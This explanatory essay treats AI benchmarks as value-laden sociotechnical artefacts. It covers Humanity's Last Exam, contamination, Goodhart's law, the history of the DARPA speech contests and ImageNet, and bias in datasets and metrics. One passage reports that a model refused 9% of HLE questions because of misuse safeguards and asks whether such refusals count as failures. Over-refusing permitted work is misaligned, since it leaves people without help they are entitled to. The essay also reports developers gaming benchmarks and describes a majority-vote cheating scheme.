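# AI benchmarks as sociotechnical artefacts: how evaluation carries values, steers development and divides research

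## What is an AI benchmark, and what makes it sociotechnical?

An AI benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare artificial intelligence systems by score. It has a task, a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a new system, researchers use them to show that one method beats another, and some laws now refer to them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a surveyor cut a groove into a surface as a fixed point for measuring heights.

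A growing body of work treats benchmarks as sociotechnical artefacts, meaning technical objects whose design and effects depend on the people and institutions that make and use them. On this view, a benchmark score depends partly on what its makers thought worth testing, and once enough people care about the score, the benchmark influences which systems companies build.

The usual definition of a benchmark comes from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as "a particular combination of a dataset or sets of datasets" and a metric, which a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and adopts as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". The task is a problem as the dataset specifies it. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score, and the system with the best score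 so far is the "state of the art". Because the definition includes adoption, a set of questions and answers that nobody uses to compare systems is a dataset but not a benchmark.

### One benchmark from start to finish

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a convenient example because its makers documented nearly every step. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, organised it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the exam. The two organisations wanted a harder test because large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older and widely used exam of the same kind.

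The task is to answer academic questions at expert level. Every question must have one short answer that a marker can check, so the organisers barred open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. They also barred anything to do with weapons of mass destruction.

The organisers collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries and offered $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Contributors first had to try each question on the leading models of the day. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Two rounds of human review and later corrections left a public set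 of 2,500, and the organisers keep a further set private.

The contributors also supplied the reference answers, each with a worked solution. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, and the organisers' own audit put expert disagreement with the published answers at 15.4%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard, passing 668 items unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. The team works at Alibaba, which develops competing models, so it has a stake in the result, but the way questions were selected also gives reason to expect such errors. The filter was designed to keep questions that models failed, and when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing.

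HLE's main metric is accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each answer by comparing it with the reference. The organisers also report calibration error, which measures how far a system's stated confidence differs from its success rate. Each system has to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A system that states 90% confidence throughout and gets 10% right has an error of 80 percentage points. The original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), took high values as a sign of hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a system could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

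HLE's combined score is a plain average over all questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. A ten-point improvement in mathematics therefore raises the overall score by 4.1 points, while the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences raises it by 0.9. Some organisations also combine whole benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines ten of them, including HLE, into one "Intelligence Index". In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that index with 64.9, having set the highest score on five of the ten benchmarks.

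The last part is the leaderboard, a public ranking by score. On the official one, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the higher scores have a margin of error of about two points either way. A system's rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole margin lies above its own. After an update in September 2026, the top score was 54.80%, and the next five systems, scoring from 46.50% down to 44.32%, shared second place. Two of those five scored 46.50% and 46.44% on accuracy but had calibration errors of 20 and 51. The leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy alone, although the one with the lower calibration error would be much more useful to anyone who wants to know when to trust an answer.

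Other leaderboards use the same questions under different rules. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* covers systems that are allowed to use tools such as web search, and it lists Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 together at 64.5%. Fable 5 scored 53% in the run by Artificial Analysis. An HLE score therefore means little unless the test conditions are also known.

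### Contamination and saturation

Developers train a system by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. Test data have to be separate, because a system trained on the test questions may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data, and it can raise a system's score. Suppose a system can solve 40% of unseen questions and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It gets that tenth right and 40% of the rest, so it scores 46%.

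HLE's questions are public, and Zoom AI warns that search engines have indexed copies of them, so a system with web access can look up answers during the test. A set of private questions serves as a check, because a system's much higher score on the public set would indicate that it had access to the answers. Scale Labs does not publish scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. Another remedy is to write new test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company acknowledged that the model might have been exposed to those flaws before, so it built a new version of the test for June to August 2026.

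A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. The first HLE results, in early 2025, ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. On other tests, GPT-6 Astra has reached 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A test may also saturate well short of 100%. If every answer disputed in HLE's audit were wrong, a flawless system would score only about 85%, and differences near that ceiling would mostly reflect which errors in the answer key a system happened to match.

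### Who wants the scores

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that benchmarks serve several groups with different purposes. Developers run them repeatedly while building a system, as a cheap way to check whether the latest change helped. At release, developers want a score to advertise, and they will pay for it. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test. Buyers want to know which system will do their job at a price they can accept. Researchers want to learn which methods work and what a system can do in general.

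Benchmarks give regulators grounds for decisions. Under the European Union's AI Act, they will help to show whether a high-risk system is accurate, robust and secure enough, and to decide which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk. Journalists use them to gauge progress or to tell readers whether a new product is worth the money. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compared the doubled price with a performance gain of 5.7 percent.

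A single average cannot serve all these people equally well. A hospital can learn little from a medical assistant's HLE score about how the product handles the hospital's patient records, and a regulator worried about a rare but dangerous failure will not detect it from an average score.

So many people reward high scores that developers have reason to raise them by any available means. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in the 1970s, is the rule of thumb that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without any leak of test items. Branford and Kraft describe the suspicion that developers choose training examples that resemble SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, so closely that the result is much like memorisation. They also report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief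 AI scientist, admitted that the team behind the Llama 4 models used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so a developer who trains a system hard on mathematics to top a mathematics test may well make it better at mathematics. The developer can check by testing the system on new questions of the same kind. If the score holds up, the training has improved the system's mathematical ability and not just its performance on the original test.

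### Artefacts with politics

The idea behind "sociotechnical" is older than AI benchmarks. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that people can judge machines and structures for the ways they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as for their efficiency and side effects. He argued against both technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts, and the view that only the surrounding social or economic system matters. He granted that the second view has an "obvious wisdom", but thought it left the technical things themselves unexamined.

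His best-known example was a set of low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He said the planner Robert Moses had built them low to keep out buses, and so the poorer people who rode them. Bernward Joerges disputed this history in 1999. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, defenders replied that the general point survives even if the details are wrong. They may be right, but the dispute is a reminder that a designer's intentions and a structure's effects on people are separate matters of fact, and that a convincing account of one doesn't prove the other.

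Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star applied a similar idea to categories and standards. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they examined systems such as the international classification of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Officials and professionals applied these systems until the categories seemed simply to describe the world. Branford and Kraft borrow Bowker and Star's phrase "material force in the world" for benchmarks that have become standards. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that relies on an automatic scoring tool called Perspective API. Researchers used the tool's scores so widely that, for many purposes, "toxic text" came to mean text that the tool gave a high score.

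### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on benchmarks often claim in a single sentence that a test carries values, that it has influence and that it harms some people. *The Benchmark Trap* opens by calling benchmarks artefacts that "shape competition, power, and research priorities", and Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, holds that they "shape what models appear to be" while marginalising other value perspectives. These claims are separate, because a test could carry values without having influence, or have influence without harming anyone.

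The most modest claim is that design choices reflect values. A benchmark is value-laden, meaning that it depends on judgements about what matters as well as on facts. The weak form of this claim is hard to deny, since somebody had to decide that HLE would be two-fifths mathematics. A sceptic can reply that the values involved are only epistemic values, qualities prized in knowledge or theories, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, and that all science relies on them. But even epistemic values can diverge, as accuracy and calibration do on the HLE leaderboard, and some choices involve values of other kinds. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of HLE's questions because of safeguards against misuse, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 stayed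 at or near the top of several tests under this arrangement but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The data cannot settle whether a cautious refusal is a failure. Evidence for the claim comes from the makers' stated reasons and from rescoring, which means applying another defensible rule to the same answers to see whether the ranking changes. If it never does, the values are present but do not affect the ranking.

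A stronger claim is that using a benchmark changes what people research and build. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) separates this social role from the role benchmarks play in drawing inferences about models. The separation is sound, because how well a test measures does not determine how much it influences research. The rise in HLE scores since 2025 does not show that benchmarks change what people work on, since general progress would have raised the scores anyway. A benchmark's popularity does not show it either, since researchers may adopt a benchmark because they were already moving towards the problem it tests. Better evidence would be developers' records of why they chose one project over another, or a comparison of similar problems where only some acquired a prominent benchmark.

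The most contentious claim is that these effects favour some groups over others. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks reward well-funded laboratories and disadvantage both smaller ones and users under-represented in the test data, and that this can happen even if nobody intends it. Their evidence includes an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which over-represented men and Western places. Showing that such a skew contributes to harm would also require evidence that systems serve the under-represented groups worse and that the benchmark is part of the reason. English text is far more plentiful than text in most languages, so developers might have neglected other languages even without benchmarks. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare how systems improved across languages with similar amounts of text, only some of which had gained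 a widely followed benchmark.

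## How did benchmarks become the measure of progress in AI?

For its first thirty years, AI research had no agreed way to tell whether it was making progress. The founders, several of whom met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted different things. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems as people do, John McCarthy wanted programs that followed formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts working together. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of the field based on 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that these camps could not settle their differences because they disagreed on what made a theory good.

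### Funding without tests

Much of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early work on computing, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, and for decades afterwards it gave leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Some of these researchers also helped the agency plan its next projects.

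Even in the 1980s, many programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history on how one could judge a project at a meeting by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", and by the reactions of other grantees. In effect, the grantees judged one another, and those with good reputations kept receiving funding.

Researchers could mostly show outsiders success on toy problems, such as sliding the discs of a puzzle or stacking blocks in a simulated room. These successes rarely carried over to larger problems, because the number of possibilities a program had to consider grew exponentially. Researchers still made bold forecasts. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

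The sharpest critic was John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the invention of the transistor. In 1966 he wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academy of Sciences. Three years later, in a letter to an acoustics journal, he compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". He also complained that researchers built elaborate systems that gave nobody any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended funding for computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

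The rest of AI also collapsed later. Expert systems, which drew conclusions from facts and if-then rules that specialists had entered by hand, worked well on narrow jobs such as sorting bank customers by the loans they qualified for. Investors then backed them for much harder jobs, including medical diagnosis. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule excluding it. By 1984, Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, were warning the public about the technology's limits. In the late 1980s companies closed and grants dried up, a period that people in the field call an AI winter.

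A better way to judge progress had been available since 1959. That year, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, creating what *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) identifies as the first machine learning benchmark. Highleyman mailed the data to other researchers on punch cards. One of them, Woody Bledsoe, developed his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, getting about 60% wrong. Later groups reduced the error rate to 41.7% and then 31.7%, compared with 15.7% for people reading the same characters. But fewer than twenty copies of the data may have circulated, and Highleyman had left the field by 1963. No funder required researchers to use his test, and they faced no consequences for ignoring it or doing badly on it.

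### The DARPA speech contests

According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget for speech recognition in 1985 and wanted to show what the agency was getting for its money. He proposed a contest on recordings that the competitors had not seen, and DARPA was in a position to require it. The arrangement became known as the common task framework, in which researchers compete on shared data with a hidden test set and one agreed metric. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of its March workshop, names Commander Sears as the programme's manager at the time, although histories usually credit a later manager, Charles Wayne, with starting the contests.

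DARPA chose the task of transcribing spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, many of them naval terms and place names. Texas Instruments recorded the speakers. The National Bureau of Standards, a government agency that later became NIST, selected the test sentences and set the rules. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the process. Two competitors, Carnegie Mellon and the research company BBN, each received 100 test sentences in the last week of February and had to report results for all of them. They could not tune their systems on the test material. Three speakers also visited both laboratories to read 30 sentences each live, but the systems were so slow that they processed only three to five of the sentences in half an hour, and the laboratories processed the rest afterwards.

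Each laboratory reported how many whole sentences it had transcribed correctly and how many individual words it had recognised. A system can replace a word, leave one out or insert one that nobody said, and the percentage of words recognised doesn't count insertions. If a speaker says eight words and a system gets seven right, mistakes one and adds two, it has recognised 87.5% of the words but made three errors, an error rate of 37.5%. Spelling conventions could also affect the score. BBN's system produced "San Diego" as two words where the official list had one, and a scoring program that compared the two literally would have counted a correct answer as wrong. In March 1987 each laboratory still used its own scoring software, but the bureau issued a common version in time for the next round in October.

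According to Koch and Peterson, the winner got the grant and every competitor had to share its methods so that the losers could learn from the result. In 1987 less was at stake than this suggests, because DARPA was already sponsoring both BBN and Carnegie Mellon to develop their systems, and they stood to gain or lose only future support.

The two systems used opposing approaches that researchers had long argued over. Carnegie Mellon's relied on knowledge about language that people had written down. One component used more than 150 rules to work out how speakers might pronounce each word. One rule allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to be either a separate vowel or a "y" sound. BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a series of unseen states, each making certain sounds more or less probable. The model estimates these probabilities from recordings and then searches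 for the words most likely to have produced a given utterance. John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

They report that BBN won narrowly in 1987 and by a wide margin the next year, when five more teams took part. The 1987 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Pallett (1988) notes in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that BBN and Carnegie Mellon transcribed different sets of recorded sentences that year. BBN's system had also trained on the voices of the people it was tested on, while Carnegie Mellon's was tested on unfamiliar speakers, which is harder. BBN had also written the sentences that the speakers read. The first DARPA benchmark had a contamination problem too, because both laboratories had the full list of sentences and in some cases fitted their grammars (the rules for which words could follow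 which) to all of it, including the test sentences.

The bureau did not give every system the same 300 recordings until June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon, which had lost the earlier contest, had built a new system, SPHINX, using the winner's method, hidden Markov models. That is better evidence than the first scores that the contest had settled the matter. BBN told DARPA in its final report that its system had the highest accuracy to date on the government's 1,000-word test.

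Earlier arguments had failed to settle the question because each side could reject the other's idea of a good theory. But anyone who wanted to build a speech recogniser had to agree that getting the words right mattered. Counting word errors was crude, since it treated a missing "the" like a missing "not", but both sides had to report the result, and the organisers could repeat the test on new sentences. The contest showed which method transcribed speech better, but it did not settle the broader dispute over which came closer to how people understand language.

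### Did the contests follow the AI winter or help cause it?

Koch and Peterson present benchmarking as a response to the funding collapse. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reverses the order, saying that the 1987 test helped bring on a 25-year AI winter by showing that the leading AI could not beat "dumb" statistics. The article links to Koch and Peterson's own history when it makes this claim.

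Judging by the dates, Koch and Peterson are right about speech recognition but go too far when they describe DARPA as moving into a vacuum left by the failure of expert systems. Pallett cites a DARPA planning paper on evaluation from December 1985, more than a year before the first contest. It came from the Strategic Computing programme, on which DARPA was then spending heavily, so the agency was already planning tests before the collapse of the late 1980s. The tests came after the much longer drought in speech research that followed Pierce's attacks.

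Quanta's version has more serious problems. The workshop proceedings call the March 1987 test a dress rehearsal, only two laboratories took it, and the bureau circulated its analysis among DARPA's own researchers. The test seems unlikely to have frightened off investors in medical and banking software, which was already in trouble for other reasons. The result may have slightly hurt the reputation of rule-based AI. But speech and language research, which the contest tested, received almost continuous government funding for the next three decades.

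### From government test to public dataset

In 1987, the year of the first DARPA contest, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online so that he could compare his algorithms with other people's. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers could use it without applying to DARPA or winning a contract, and could test their methods against published results whenever they liked. The purpose of testing had shifted from helping a funder choose between contractors to helping researchers show one another that a new method was better.

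At the main machine learning conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta objected that the repository let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements to existing algorithms. Koch and Peterson found that a state-of-the-art score gradually became more or less a requirement for publication at the leading venues, though it didn't guarantee acceptance. Reviewers still judged papers, but they now expected a table of results.

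MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers at Bell Labs assembled in the 1990s, became the best known of these public tests. The digits came from NIST, which had collected its training set from Census Bureau employees and its test set from high school students. The Bell Labs team mixed the two groups so that systems would not be trained on one population and tested on the other. The common version has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999, a simple linear classifier misread 12% of the test digits. The best neural network misread 0.7%, and a support vector machine, a rival method with a stronger mathematical theory behind it, misread 0.8%, or ten more digits.

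With results this close, researchers had little reason to abandon one method for another on accuracy alone. That changed with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs used for an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. Competitors sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's.

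AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. It differed mainly in size, with about 60 million adjustable parameters compared with about 10,000, and its makers could train it only because they used graphics processors designed for video games. Neural networks had also been improving on other image tests and in language work, so they would probably have spread without the contest. But the contest let everyone see a large difference at once, on a test that supporters of rival methods had also entered. Research on neural networks grew very quickly from 2013, and Koch and Peterson argue that it crowded out the alternatives. Google, Facebook and other companies that could afford larger networks became the main judges of progress, taking over much of the influence that government had held.

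Other sciences adopted benchmarking. Since 1994, researchers have competed to predict the shapes of proteins in a contest called CASP. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose models far outperformed earlier methods there, won a Nobel Prize in 2024. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes it as the first Nobel Prize for research driven by a benchmark. By then, scientists were using benchmarks to decide whether someone had made a discovery, as well as to compare algorithms.

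### Why benchmarks worked

One explanation is that benchmarks made research easy to repeat. The statistician David Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility", which arises when researchers share data and code that others can run immediately, and compete on a task with an agreed score. Someone who reads about a new method can run it the same day, change one part and see whether the score improves. If it does, the improved version becomes the starting point for everyone else. Hardt and Recht quote a recollection that researchers in the DARPA programme who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

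Frequent testing should also have made the tests unreliable. Statisticians advise keeping test data in a "vault" until the work is finished, because repeatedly adjusting a model after seeing its test score fits the model to the test. Machine learning researchers instead put the test data on the internet and ran their models on it tens of thousands of times. Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

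Suppose researchers try k models on a test with n questions. If they choose all the models before seeing any results, the largest gap between a test score and a model's true performance grows roughly in line with √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to choose each model, the gap can grow in line with √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, leaving out constant factors, the gap is about 3 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. A cheat could produce the larger gap by submitting 1,000 sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeping those that scored above 50%, and answering each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would score well on this test, but the method would do no better than chance on new questions.

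To find out whether years of reuse had spoiled the tests, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one. If reuse had spoiled the tests, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since their makers had the most earlier results to learn from, yet on CIFAR-10 they lost the least. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had done little harm.

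Hardt concludes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another but scores do not. He also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When its creators trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A laboratory could therefore rely on ImageNet to judge which of two designs was better, even though the exact accuracy figure meant little elsewhere.

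Hardt and Recht offer two explanations, which they consider partial, for why reusing test sets did so little damage. Different models tend to classify the same images correctly, so thousands of models produce far fewer distinct patterns of answers than they would in the worst case. Researchers also pay attention mainly to results that beat the record, so most test runs have little effect on what they try next.

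This evidence makes it plausible that benchmarks helped the field choose better methods, but it does not show how much slower progress would have been without them. Hardt argues that if AI has progressed, benchmarks must "in some sense" have worked. However, faster processors and larger datasets arrived in the same years, and AlexNet depended on both.

### From methods to finished systems

In the ImageNet contest, everyone could train on the same images, so a higher score was some evidence of a better method. DARPA's contractors had agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers in 1988 for the same reason. This practice gradually faded from language benchmarks. GLUE, released in 2018, was meant to test whether one model could serve many purposes. It averaged results over nine tasks with English text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Developers usually took a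 model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it a little further on each task.

MMLU, which followed in 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Developers normally test a model on it without task-specific training, to measure how much the model has learned from general training. The score therefore reflects the combined effect of method, data and spending, which makes it a better measure of a finished product than of a research idea. Chief executives began to quote MMLU scores to shareholders.

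Hardt argues that this undermines the stable rankings that had made benchmarks useful. One model may beat another only because its training data contained more material like the test, much as a weaker student can beat a stronger one by cramming. He proposes giving every model the same extra practice on the task before testing it. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the best ones. Marking becomes difficult once systems know more than the people who check their answers. Another model can do the marking, but it tends to favour its own work. Researchers can use a small number of human judgements to correct its marks statistically, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the one doing the marking, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human judgements.

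The tests of agents that became prominent in 2025 and 2026 avoid part of this problem because a program can check the outcome, so the marker does not need to be more capable than the system. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. SWE-bench gives the agent a real fault in a piece of software and runs the project's own tests to check the repair. Terminal-Bench (2025) gives it tasks to complete on a computer through typed commands. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) puts it in unfamiliar games, where it must discover the rules and the goal by playing.

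These tests are meant to show how much work a system can do by itself, which companies want to know before handing over a job. But, as with HLE, the score depends on the test conditions, which here include the software that connects the model to its tools. The tests are also much easier to write for programming than for teaching or management, where no program can check whether the job was done well.

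## Where do values enter a benchmark's design?

Benchmark makers decide what to test when, for example, they choose programming tasks because a program can check the results. They also make at least five other decisions: where to find test items, which answers count as correct, which metric to use, how to combine the results into a ranking, and under what conditions to run the test. They could reasonably have made each decision differently, and the alternative would often have suited different people.

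### The task

Object recognition became the main task in computer vision, although human sight does much more than name objects. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that this choice needs to be justified. Naming objects is useful and easy to score, but somebody has to choose the categories first, which leads to disputes when the task is to label people by gender. The standard tests also don't penalise models for recognising objects differently from people, and vision models rely far more on texture and less on shape than people do. This is fine for a company that only wants to sort its photographs, but a researcher who wanted machines to see as people do would need a different test.

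Some task choices are harder to defend. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that leading vision conferences accepted work on editing pictures of women to put make-up on their faces or change their trousers into miniskirts. Researchers could have tested the same editing methods on pictures of furniture.

In language research, SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, averages scores on eight tasks to track progress towards "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English". HELM, a later and much larger collection of tests for language models, drops the idea of one general ability. It selects tasks for their use in society, including the detection of toxic language, and reports several metrics besides accuracy. It also acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that others might want a different one. This gives critics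 specific choices to dispute, though it doesn't make the list right.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare benchmarks with IQ tests. An IQ test, like GLUE, combines scores on a set of tasks into one number. Intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick concept", one that both describes and praises, as "healthy" and "open-minded" do. Listing the abilities that make up intelligence therefore requires deciding which abilities are worth having.

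Psychologists have tried to avoid this with statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed estimating a hidden factor, g, to explain this. Values can still enter through the researchers' choice of tasks, and some worry that different tasks would produce a different g. Researchers also have to show that g matters, which they do using its ability to predict things people already care about: health, school results and careers. British schools used IQ tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. A child who received less teaching because of a low score could then do worse on later tests, which would make the first score look correct.

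The comparison is more convincing for broad benchmarks than for narrow ones such as DARPA's speech test, which raised few questions about which abilities are worth having. A low score also does not harm a model, whereas it could keep a child from getting a better education. The moral case against a bad benchmark therefore has to rest on its effects on the people who build or use the systems.

### The items

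ImageNet's creators collected pictures from several search engines and translated their search terms into several languages to get more variety. Only about a tenth of the results were correct, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to click on the pictures that matched a given category. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies which found that most of the pictures in the ImageNet contest came from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them had difficulty with pictures from elsewhere. The creators could have set a quota for each region, but this would have been slower and more expensive. Searching the web favoured people whose homes and streets were already well represented there.

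Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for similar patterns in text. They read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks, and a second reader coded each paper independently. For 20 of the datasets, they matched the people and places in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and counted gender, occupation, religion and location. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English, and only 12 of the papers mentioned the language.

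The United States accounted for 56% of the place names found in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the United Kingdom for another 9%. In StrategyQA the figures were 31% and 15%. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to compare. In CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". One question asks what a man working hard on his sculpture was practising, and another what a woman did with the clothes after washing them. Neither answer depends on gender, so the question writers could have swapped the man and the woman.

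Whether a skew counts as a bias depends on what the items ought to represent. BoolQ's questions came from real Google searches, so they partly reflect what English-speaking users wanted to know, and a company with mostly American customers might want that. A developer testing how well a system would serve people in Kenya would need other questions. The authors define bias as a skew that follows existing inequalities of power, which is a moral standard as well as a statistical one. They acknowledge that they could not test whether the makers' backgrounds caused the skew, because the papers gave too little information about the makers and annotators.

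### The labels and the labellers

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning that researchers began in the 1980s. The full collection has 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 are kinds of people. In 2009 the creators removed the words that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive words remained. Yang and colleagues, who included two of the creators, later asked 12 graduate students to review the people categories. The students flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Some were slurs, while others, such as categories for religion or sexual orientation, could cause offence if a system applied them to the wrong person. Of the remaining 1,239, the team judged that only 158 could be seen in a picture. A photograph cannot show that somebody is a philanthropist, for instance, so that label mostly records what the labeller thinks a philanthropist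 looks like.

These numbers are for the full collection. Only three categories in the ImageNet contest were for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the offensive labels had little to do with who won in 2012. The clean-up also required judgement. The 12 students came from one university department and four countries, and the team accepted that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. A museum cataloguing portraits might well want to keep some of the religious categories.

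Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, proposed that researchers trace the history of benchmark datasets, including whose values influenced the choice of data. The question-answering papers show that there may be little to trace. For 17 of the 29 benchmarks that relied on human annotators, the papers gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none of the papers gave their age, gender or ethnicity. The only countries named were in North America.

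Labels can also be wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are errors, and up to 10% in some. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, theoretical work has shown that noisy labels need not spoil a ranking, and that with unreliable labellers it is best to collect only one label per item. Random mistakes lower the scores of good and bad systems alike. But when most labellers share a mistake, such as hearing a certain dialect as rude, a system that makes the same mistake will score higher, and hiring more labellers of the same kind will not help.

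### The metric

If 1,000 patients take a medical test and 10 of them are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses all 10 ill patients. A model that detects 9 of the 10 but raises 50 false alarms makes 51 mistakes, so it is 94.9% accurate. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would place the first model above the second, even though the first is useless for detecting illness.

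Other metrics reverse this ranking. Recall, the share of ill patients found, is 0% for the first model and 90% for the second. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which for the second model is only 9 in 59, or about 15%. A common compromise, F1, combines the two. It divides twice the number of correct alarms by that same figure plus the number of false alarms and missed cases. The second model scores 18/69, or 0.26, and the first scores zero.

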